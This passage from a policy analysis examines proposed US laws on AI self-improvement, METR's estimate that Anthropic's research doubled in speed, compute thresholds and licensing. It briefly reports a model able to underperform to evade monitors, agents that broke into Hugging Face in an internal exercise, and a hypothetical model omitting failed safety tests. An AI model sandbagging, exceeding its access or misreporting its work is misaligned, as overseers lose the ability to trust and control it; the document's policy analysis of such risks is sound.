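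Case (c) has a different weakness. The person makes a single decision and can take a week over it, but has to rely on the model's account of thousands of experiments that nobody watched. If the model leaves out a failed safety test, the person's approval is no safeguard, and a flaw in the model's goals could pass to its successor. Sanders told Cappelletti that he feared a superintelligence that could "act independently of human control". A person can be involved in the process without controlling it, as the engineer with 14 seconds is.

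Lawmakers have faced the problem of token human review outside AI research. EU data protection law restricts important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, and European regulators have advised since 2018 that companies cannot avoid the rule by adding token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. American banks showed in 2010 what can happen without such a standard. Courts required signed foreclosure documents, and bank employees admitted to signing thousands a month without checking what was in them.

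Congress could borrow the European standard and also require that the reviewer see the raw results as well as the model's summary, have time to study them, and be able to stop the work without asking a manager. Khanna's plan would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the new agency. They would help enforce such a rule because they could watch the reviews. They could also slip in proposals with a deliberate flaw and see whether the reviewer noticed. Airport security services run a similar test when they add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. This would be a better check than counting rejections, which may be rare because a good model's proposals deserve approval.

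A rule like this would become harder to satisfy as models improved. A competent engineer who can judge an experiment that a colleague might have designed may not be able to judge one that rests on mathematics no person has worked through, however much time she has. Once the company could not find a reviewer who met the standard, it would have to stop the research or give the model problems that people could still follow.

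## How much AI research AI already does, and bills that would track it

However Congress worded a ban on self-improvement, someone would have to find out how much of a developer's research its models were doing. Outsiders can rarely see this, because a company may use its best models internally for months before anyone else does, and it decides what to publish about the work. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which gave a team of outsiders access.

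### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time researchers, was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

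METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make almost two years of its old progress in one. Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

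When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case the doubling is overstated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A faster rise in scores also doesn't prove that AI caused it, because people find better training methods too. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress across the industry had already sped up with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but had no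 decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and arguably one for people who fear a race to welcome the redactions, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

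The public learned more from even the redacted report than from Anthropic. In August the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR said that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

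Anthropic uses this factor of two as a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and covers only the models Anthropic had by July 15. METR found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was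 low.

METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". A ban that applied only when no person was involved would therefore probably not have covered Anthropic in October 2026. A ban on systems that greatly accelerate research might have, if a court counted a doubling as great acceleration and accepted METR's guess about the cause.

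### Bottlenecks the assessment may have missed

Chan and Huamani reported that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. If that is right, better models could speed up the research further, and the acceleration would compound. However, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

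A bottleneck could also appear later. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 500 experiments a week, and its researchers and models together produce 300 good ideas for experiments, so chips don't limit its research. If better models raise the number of good ideas to 1,000, half of them have to wait, and further improvements in the models' ideas will help much less.

Judgment may be another bottleneck, and benchmarks made up of well-specified tasks are a poor way to detect it. METR examined this in a separate study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. METR usually times people on a large set of tasks and measures how long a task can get before models fail at it. Its original study, from March 2025, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled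 about every four months. The new study added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Deciding which research is worth doing is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug. While models remain weak at it, people have to choose the direction, and the loop can't run much faster than they can choose well. But models have improved quickly at most things developers could find a way to train them on. Training is harder when nobody can quickly check whether an answer was good, so judgment may improve later than coding, but Congress would be rash to rely on that delay.

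### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic had raised the subject five months before METR's report, in *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 4 essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. They warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune (*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). They distinguished the help that AI already gives from full recursive self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors entirely. Anthropic said such self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

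Fortune's headline said that Anthropic was urging a global pause, but the essay's wording is weaker. According to the passage Scientific American quoted, it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ...". A company can want that option without wanting anyone to use it yet. Governments can't create it immediately, because they would first need a way to tell how fast the research was going and whether companies had really slowed down.

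The essay reported, as part of its evidence, that Anthropic's staff were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, notes that other kinds of work can limit how much code people produce. If engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. So an eightfold rise means that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that people now write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing, or both. Because some of the extra code may be of this less valuable kind, the research was not necessarily going eight times as fast.

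Staff surveys don't settle this question. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack in October, some employees estimated that AI sped up their work as much as twelvefold, but METR gave the answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic was using to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

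Even careful answers may measure the wrong thing. In a survey that month, METR (2026) asked separately about "speed" (how much less time a task takes) and "value" (how much more useful work gets done). A researcher who used to draw three charts for a paper might now have a model draw thirty in the same time, but that probably doesn't make the paper ten times better.

OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a rate, and judged that GPT-6 Astra stayed below its "High" threshold for self-improvement. The 2025 version of its safety framework set that threshold at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI's judgment seems hard to reconcile with reports of tenfold speed-ups at a rival with comparable models. The two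 companies may differ in how well they use their models, but the methods also differ, since OpenAI was judging what one model can do while METR was estimating the pace of a whole company.

Another weakness of testing a single model is that it may be able to underperform without being caught. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this when researchers deliberately pushed it to evade its monitors. Nothing suggests that it did so when OpenAI tested it for self-improvement. But if a ban depended on such tests, a low score would be less reassuring than it looks, especially since the company running the tests would want a low score.

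### How coding can speed up eightfold and research by half

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Engineers spend 40 of them on code, 20 on reading, planning and judging results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. The table shows what happens if AI makes only the coding eight times as fast, and what it would take to double the speed of the whole project.

| | Before AI | Coding 8 times as fast | All human work 6 times as fast |
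|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40 hours | 5 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Reading, planning and judging | 20 hours | 20 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Waiting for experiments | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 65 hours | 50 hours |
| Speed of the whole project | 1 | about 1.5 | 2 |

In the middle column, the company can truthfully report an eightfold gain in coding, although its research is only about one and a half times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours. In the last column, AI has to make everything people do six times as fast to double the project's speed without faster experiments.

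Cotra makes a similar argument about METR's estimate. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and on how well the developer's methods use that computing. If the computing grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration must come from better methods, which must then improve more than twice as fast. She estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for doubt about METR's figure. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. She assumes that these matter about equally, which in her model means squaring the speed-up in methods, so AI must be making the labour four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so by now the labour speed-up may have to be about tenfold just to keep up the pace.

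Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls. She also calls it very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered only half as much as experiments, she would have to cube the number instead of squaring it, which would give 8 to 27 before the last step. The match may therefore be partly luck, especially since METR had a low opinion of the polls.

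A developer could thus accurately report an eightfold gain in code, a tenfold gain in labour and a doubling of overall progress in the same month. A law that capped developers' speed-up would have to specify which of these it meant. It would also need a fixed starting date, because if regulators compared each year with the year before, a company that doubled its pace and then held it would appear not to have sped up in later years.

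### The forecasts that followed

METR's report quickly changed some influential forecasts. On November 10 the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagined automated research leading rapidly to superintelligence, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI in proportional terms gives nearly the same number, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

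All of them now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will be so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

Lifland and colleagues got late 2027 by extending a graph of how much of Anthropic's research is automated, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's reports of their own productivity. Their full model, which accounts for AI speeding up further research, gave February 2027 once they fitted it to the 1.7 figure. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the group. If the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range, several of the forecasts would move later. Lifland and colleagues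 also said that they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz was less surprised. He thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time, and noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 when it released another model six weeks earlier. He also recalled that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Well-informed people disagree this much about something that is already happening, so it seems reasonable for the government to collect the figures itself.

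### Proposals to measure first

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They asked for a way to slow development, which is much less than a ban.

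Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act at the end of August as a response to that statement. It is now H.R. 10180. The work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, lists three tasks for it:

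- tracking how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own
- asking developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods behind those estimates
- testing directly, before a company releases a frontier model, whether the model can do AI research by itself

The second task would give officials some of what METR had to negotiate for. It might also avoid the trade-secret problem, since a company could show a federal office figures it would never publish. But a company could easily keep its figure for "work completed without human review" low if a token approval counts as review.

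A larger gap is that the bill apparently requires no disclosures from companies that don't sign a testing agreement with the government. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a summary of the bill, puts the required disclosures in the memorandums of understanding that developers sign with the government for testing before release. MeriTalk, a trade publication, likewise describes the requests as going to developers that take part in government testing. A company that disliked the new terms might decide not to sign. None of the three tasks lets CAISI stop a training run or fine anyone. If its figures showed a sudden leap, it could warn the rest of the government, but someone else would have to act.

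In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. A general duty to disclose would be stronger than the monitoring bill in one respect, because it would cover companies that refuse to sign testing agreements. But the framework has no legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts it. Like the bill, it would inform the government, which would still need separate powers to halt the research disclosed.

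Supporters of monitoring can argue that a ban without measurement would be nearly impossible to enforce. Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are handing research over to AI. METR needed eleven weeks and a company's cooperation to produce an estimate of between 1.3 and 3. A prosecutor would probably face an uncooperative company and would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Measurement might also show that a ban was unnecessary, if a bottleneck appeared and the acceleration faded. Harrigan wants the government to understand the technology "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", and a Republican can support that without supporting any limit on AI companies.

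Supporters of a ban can reply that tracking automated AI research does not by itself stop it. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers in 2027 and don't think companies are on course to align them, so they want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. On that timetable, Congress could pass the monitoring bill in the spring, receive CAISI's first good figures after the systems it was worried about existed, and only then begin debating what to do. Someone who expects those systems in the 2030s has time to wait for the figures.

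Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring every frontier developer to report the same measures and to get approval for its next training run once those measures passed a set level. But developers would then lose money by reporting high numbers. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how a company can describe a figure just under a threshold when it faces only its own policy, and a legal limit would give it a stronger reason to stay just under. The government would therefore need its own people to examine the raw data.

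Congress may be able to get a first look without passing a new law. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which could let members see the evidence that METR had to leave out.

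## The pause on advanced AI and the licences that would follow

Tracking automated research would let developers continue while officials gathered the figures. Sanders and Casar would instead stop the largest projects first and write the rules afterwards. Sanders said in a statement that Stan quoted that "you hit the brakes" when you are racing towards a cliff, because easing up on the gas pedal isn't enough.

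### What would stop on the first day

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. It would cover work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to perform that many.

Take a frontier developer with four projects on the day the president signs the bill:

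- It is halfway through training its next flagship model, which will take 5 × 10^26 operations.
- It is training a small model for phones, which will take less than 10^24.
- It sells access to its current flagship, which it finished training in the spring.
- It has found a trick that gets weapons advice out of that flagship, and wants to train the model for two more days so that it refuses.

The developer would have to stop work on the next flagship. It could finish the phone model, and it could probably go on selling the current flagship, because the pause applies to development. (The separate ban on precursor characteristics might make that model illegal anyway.)

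The safety fix takes only two days of training, but the model is already above the threshold, so on a plain reading the company would be developing an advanced system. The new department is meant to supervise such repairs, but on its first day it would have no staff to authorise one. The bill could exempt safety fixes, but the drafters would have to word the exemption tightly, because a developer can describe a good deal of ordinary training as a safety fix. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

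The pause might also affect people outside the large companies. Meta has published a model above the threshold for anyone to download. A university group that adapts this model to read medical records is arguably developing an advanced system too, even if it could do its part of the training on one rented machine.

### Which models are above the threshold

A standard estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

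operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a little shorter than a word. The six comes from the roughly six operations the computer does per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The table shows the formula applied to four published models. Meta made the two Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3. Evo 2 is a biology model trained on DNA sequences, with each letter of DNA counting as a token.

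| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion.

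OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above that level. The number must be much higher now, because frontier developers use far more computing for their flagship models than OpenAI did for GPT-4. During the pause, a company could still train new models, but only with less computing than the leading developer was using more than three years earlier.

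The European Union's AI Act uses the same number. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Such a rough measure is easier to defend in the EU than in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the EU developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces extra paperwork and can try to show that the model is harmless, while the bill would stop the project.

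Training compute is a rough measure of a model's capability. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although DeepSeek released it only five months later and used less than a tenth of the operations to train it. Better methods and data made up the difference. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, sixteen months after a model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

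More working time and better tools also improve a finished model without adding to its training total. Or a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Whether the operations used to produce those answers count towards the small model's total depends on how the law defines training. The preamble to the EU's Act counts them. If the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't, a company with a strong model from before the pause could use it to train a series of successors that would each officially count as small.

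Compute still has advantages over the other tests in the bill. A developer knows how much it will use before training starts, and a model cannot lower that figure by underperforming. A compute threshold is probably good enough for a temporary pause, because the precursor characteristics are meant to catch dangerous systems that fall below it. The threshold would work less well the longer the pause lasted.

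The threshold would therefore have to change as training gets cheaper. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the Department of Artificial Intelligence would need a similar power to keep up. But an official who can lower the threshold to 10^24 can presumably also raise it to 10^30, which would exempt every existing model and effectively end the pause. Congress could prevent that by allowing the department only to lower the threshold and keeping the power to raise it for itself.

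### What would end the pause

The bill sets no end date for the pause. According to Stan, the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. On September 3, Sanders and Casar had set a slightly looser condition, that the regulator be "up and running" with clear rules and processes for reviewing models. If a court read "fully staffed" literally, the pause might never end, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

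How long it would take depends a lot on how much of the department could be built from existing agencies and staff. President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department opened two months later because it consisted mostly of existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is probably a closer comparison. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later. It issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until that July. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could take over the staff of CAISI, the government's small AI testing centre, but it would have to recruit most of its people from the companies it would regulate, or compete with those companies for them. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess if nobody obstructs it.

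Someone would probably try to control how long the pause lasts. Opponents of AI could prolong it by delaying the new department's funding, which Congress must approve, or the appointment of its secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president who wanted to end the pause could have a new secretary issue a few pages of weak rules in the first month, since rules can be "clear" without being strict. Companies could also sue over the rules, and if a judge suspended the rules, lawyers would argue about whether the pause had resumed.

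Sanders's earlier bill of March 25, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would also impose a conditional pause, stopping the building of data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. That condition is harder to meet because it requires another act of Congress, whereas officials could end the pause in the superintelligence bill by doing the job that bill gives them.

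Critics of that moratorium such as Reason (2026) argued that Sanders worried about costs that AI might bring but ignored the "tremendous costs of the stagnation he proposes". Reason also pointed out that almost every American with a retirement account owns shares in companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to an open-ended pause on advanced AI. Investors can estimate the cost of a two-year delay, but would find this much harder for a pause that could last eighteen months or ten years, and might stop funding research that the bill would still allow.

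The condition would, however, give the companies with the most money at stake a strong interest in getting the department set up and its rules finished, because they could not resume their largest projects until both were in place. With a fixed date, they could wait out the pause while lobbying against the rules. The condition would also give them an interest in rules that were quick to write.

Congress could keep most of this pressure and still limit the delay. It might end the pause after three years unless both chambers voted to extend it. That would protect developers if the department never filled its last vacancies, but they could also wait for the pause to expire. Alternatively, Congress could replace "fully staffed" with a short list of what must exist first, such as a confirmed secretary, a published set of tests and enough reviewers to handle the first applications.

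### The department and its charters

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a company needs a government charter to be a bank. The department would also review each new model. That is much closer control than chartered banks face, since they don't need government approval for each loan.

A company would need permission at three points. It would need a charter to be in the business at all, then it would file a plan for each particular model, and it would apply for approval once that model was finished. The first two come before anyone knows what the model can do. A developer can state in advance how much compute it will use, which data it will train on and how it will secure its computers, but it can only estimate the model's abilities. The department would learn about those at the last stage, when the developer had already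 spent the money and would be pressing hardest for approval.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to license power stations in a similar way, with one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Power companies disliked spending billions before they knew whether they would be allowed to run the plant, so in 1989 the commission began to offer a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. The combined licence works for reactors because engineers can check a finished plant against the approved design. An AI developer has no comparable design, so regulators would have to rely more on the final check.

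The kind of release that needs approval also matters. Roll Call describes approval before "public deployment", while Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a republished Associated Press report, refers only to deployment. If only public release needs approval, a company could use a finished model internally for a year to build the next one, and apply only when it wanted to start selling. The rule would then not cover the use that people worried about self-improvement fear most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, so a check before public release could not have stopped them. A requirement in the development plan might have prevented the break-in if it had made OpenAI cut the agents off from the internet or watch them more closely.

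The secretary would run all this, and the expert advisory board would have no vote, at least according to the sponsors' September 3 summary. A cabinet secretary serves as long as the president wants, so an administration could replace one who refused a charter to a favoured company. Marcus's worry about authoritarians who manipulate the rules is at least as serious here as it is for the definition of superintelligence. Congress could make the charters harder to abuse by requiring the board to publish its advice on each application before the secretary decided, so that a secretary who overruled the board would have to do so in public.

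### Khanna's licences and auditors

Khanna's agency would license models once for training and again for deployment. It would also write the safety rules, audit frontier models and set standards for testing and human control. Stan lists sandboxed test environments, air gaps and kill switches among these standards. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer system where a model can run without affecting the rest. An air gap is stricter, because the computer has no connection to any outside network. Khanna would add controls to stop models from escaping the laboratories, and the agency would regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use.

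The July break-in seems to have shaped this list. Khanna's proposal is more specific about physical and technical security than the published parts of the Sanders–Casar bill, and its security rules would apply while a company was still developing a model. But the summary contains no general pause. Work that didn't involve self-improvement, or a model changing its own goals or controls, could presumably continue while the agency hired its staff. A developer might have to wait for a training licence if Khanna requires one before the agency can issue it.

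The independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory are the biggest difference. A department that reads plans and applications depends on what the company chooses to write in them, but an auditor in the building can see when a team starts a training run that was not in the plan, or hear from an engineer that the safety tests failed the first time.

Auditors who spend years in the same building as the staff they watch can also become too friendly with them. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, moves them after at most seven years. Khanna would have the auditors report directly to the agency, which helps. Their source of pay is at least as important, because an auditor paid by the laboratory has a reason to overlook problems. The auditors would also need to understand the work, and people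 who can judge frontier AI research can usually earn several times an auditor's pay by doing that research instead.

Companies would have to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Insurers might then do some of the regulator's work, since they would want to see safety tests before setting a price. This works well for car accidents, where insurers have data from millions of past claims. They have almost no comparable data for a disaster caused by AI, and no insurer could pay for the worst cases. Some might refuse to sell a policy at any price, and the insurance rule would then amount to a ban on release, even though no official had decided to impose one.

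### Testing before use

On December 4 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind some of the campaign for limits on AI, published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would also ban the most dangerous systems. No federal law requires developers to evaluate these risks before release.

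Under the Future of Life Institute's approach, testing would come before prohibition. The result of a test would presumably decide which systems the ban covered, and a developer whose model passed could go ahead. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop every project above the compute threshold until the department was ready, including projects whose models would have passed any safety test. The Institute's approach would appeal to someone who accepts that some systems are too dangerous to build but dislikes a general halt.

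Requiring testing before *use* is also stricter than requiring approval before public release, since a company could not first use a new model for its own research. The drafters would have to define "use" carefully, because developers run a model thousands of times during training, partly to check that it is safe, and the independent testers must run it too. A workable rule might allow runs for training and testing inside a sandbox and forbid any other use until the testers had finished.

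The plan's weak point is the supply of testers. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question. If every frontier model had to wait for tests of hacking, weapons and control, a long queue might soon form. Companies would then press for quicker tests, and the delay could become a pause that nobody had voted for.

### What a pause would cost in medicine and science

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticised the Sanders–Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He accepted that advanced AI raises real questions, but described its benefits as "already tangible" and many of the worst risks as speculative. He wanted safety research and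 testing to continue alongside development, and warned that the bill would help China.

The tangible benefits come from models that already exist. The pause would not by itself remove them, although the precursor ban might. It would delay the extra benefits of models that nobody has trained yet, but those benefits are predictions, as the dangers are. Castro's contrast between real gains and imagined dangers is therefore less clear than it sounds. It is a better argument against the bill's permanent ban. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases, a country that never built one would permanently give up those cures, however careful its scientists became.

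Casar answers that most AI would be unaffected, and the compute threshold partly supports this. Evo 2 was among the largest biology models when it was released, and training it took about a fifth of the operations that would trigger the pause. Programs that read medical scans or predict protein shapes are usually far smaller.

His argument is weaker for general-purpose models. A biologist may use a specialised model to predict how a protein folds, and a general one to read two hundred papers, write the analysis software and suggest the next experiment. Most of the recent improvement in what general models can do for her has come from models above the threshold. During the pause she could keep the general model she had, if the precursor ban allowed it, but it would stop improving in most of the ways that need large training runs.

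Some of the loss would be smaller than it looks, because new drugs spend years in human trials and the pause would not interrupt those. Even so, delaying useful medicine would lead to deaths. Whether the pause would save more lives than it lost depends on how much it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. As a rough calculation, about 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If a one-year pause lowered that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. To outweigh that, getting the next models a year earlier would have to prevent more than one in eight of a year's deaths, which is hard to believe. But if the pause lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and modest medical progress would save more lives than that.

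Nobody knows the right number, and this calculation leaves out future generations. Counting them would strengthen the case for the pause. The calculation also assumes that the pause lowers the risk. People who think a less careful developer abroad would build the technology first can put the number at zero or below. Castro and Casar could agree about the value of new medicines and still disagree about the bill, because they differ on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce the risk.

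Castro would rather have safety work proceed in parallel with development. This is roughly what companies do now, and the sponsors argue that it has failed. Casar complained, Roll Call reported, that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. He overstates this, since many companies sell products without prior approval, but he is right about the more dangerous industries. Airliners, reactors and new drugs need approval before they enter service or go on sale. In December 2026, no federal statute required a company to get a licence before releasing a frontier model.

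Approval systems in those industries have had very different results. The Food and Drug Administration approves around fifty new drugs in a typical year. Since 1992 it has charged companies fees that pay for reviewers, and in return it has targets for how quickly it decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Cheap gas, high building costs and the accident at Three Mile Island were a large part of the reason, but many critics also blame slow and expensive licensing. If the AI department worked like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the pause could continue in practice after it had formally ended. Neither Roll Call nor Stan mentions a deadline for the department's decisions. Sanders and Casar could add one when they reintroduce the bill, along with fees to pay for enough staff to meet it.

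### Who could afford a licence

A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, made this argument in the spring about another bill, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which would have the Department of Energy develop licensing requirements for AI. It thought that established developers "may fare fine" under licensing, while start-ups would do worse. A large company can assign fifty lawyers and engineers to an application, which a start-up with fifty employees can't do. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, some critics suspected that he wanted to keep smaller rivals out.

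The compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, at least at first. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Very few start-ups spend that much on training one model, but a well-funded one can, and the price falls every year. Unless the department raised the threshold, the number of small companies needing a charter would grow each year, but raising it would allow more capable models to be trained without one.

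The pause would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the largest projects to stop. Rivals below the threshold could use the time to train models up to it, but not beyond it. But a developer that already had a model above 10^25 could keep selling it, if the precursor ban allowed, and no newcomer could train a competitor of the same size during the pause.

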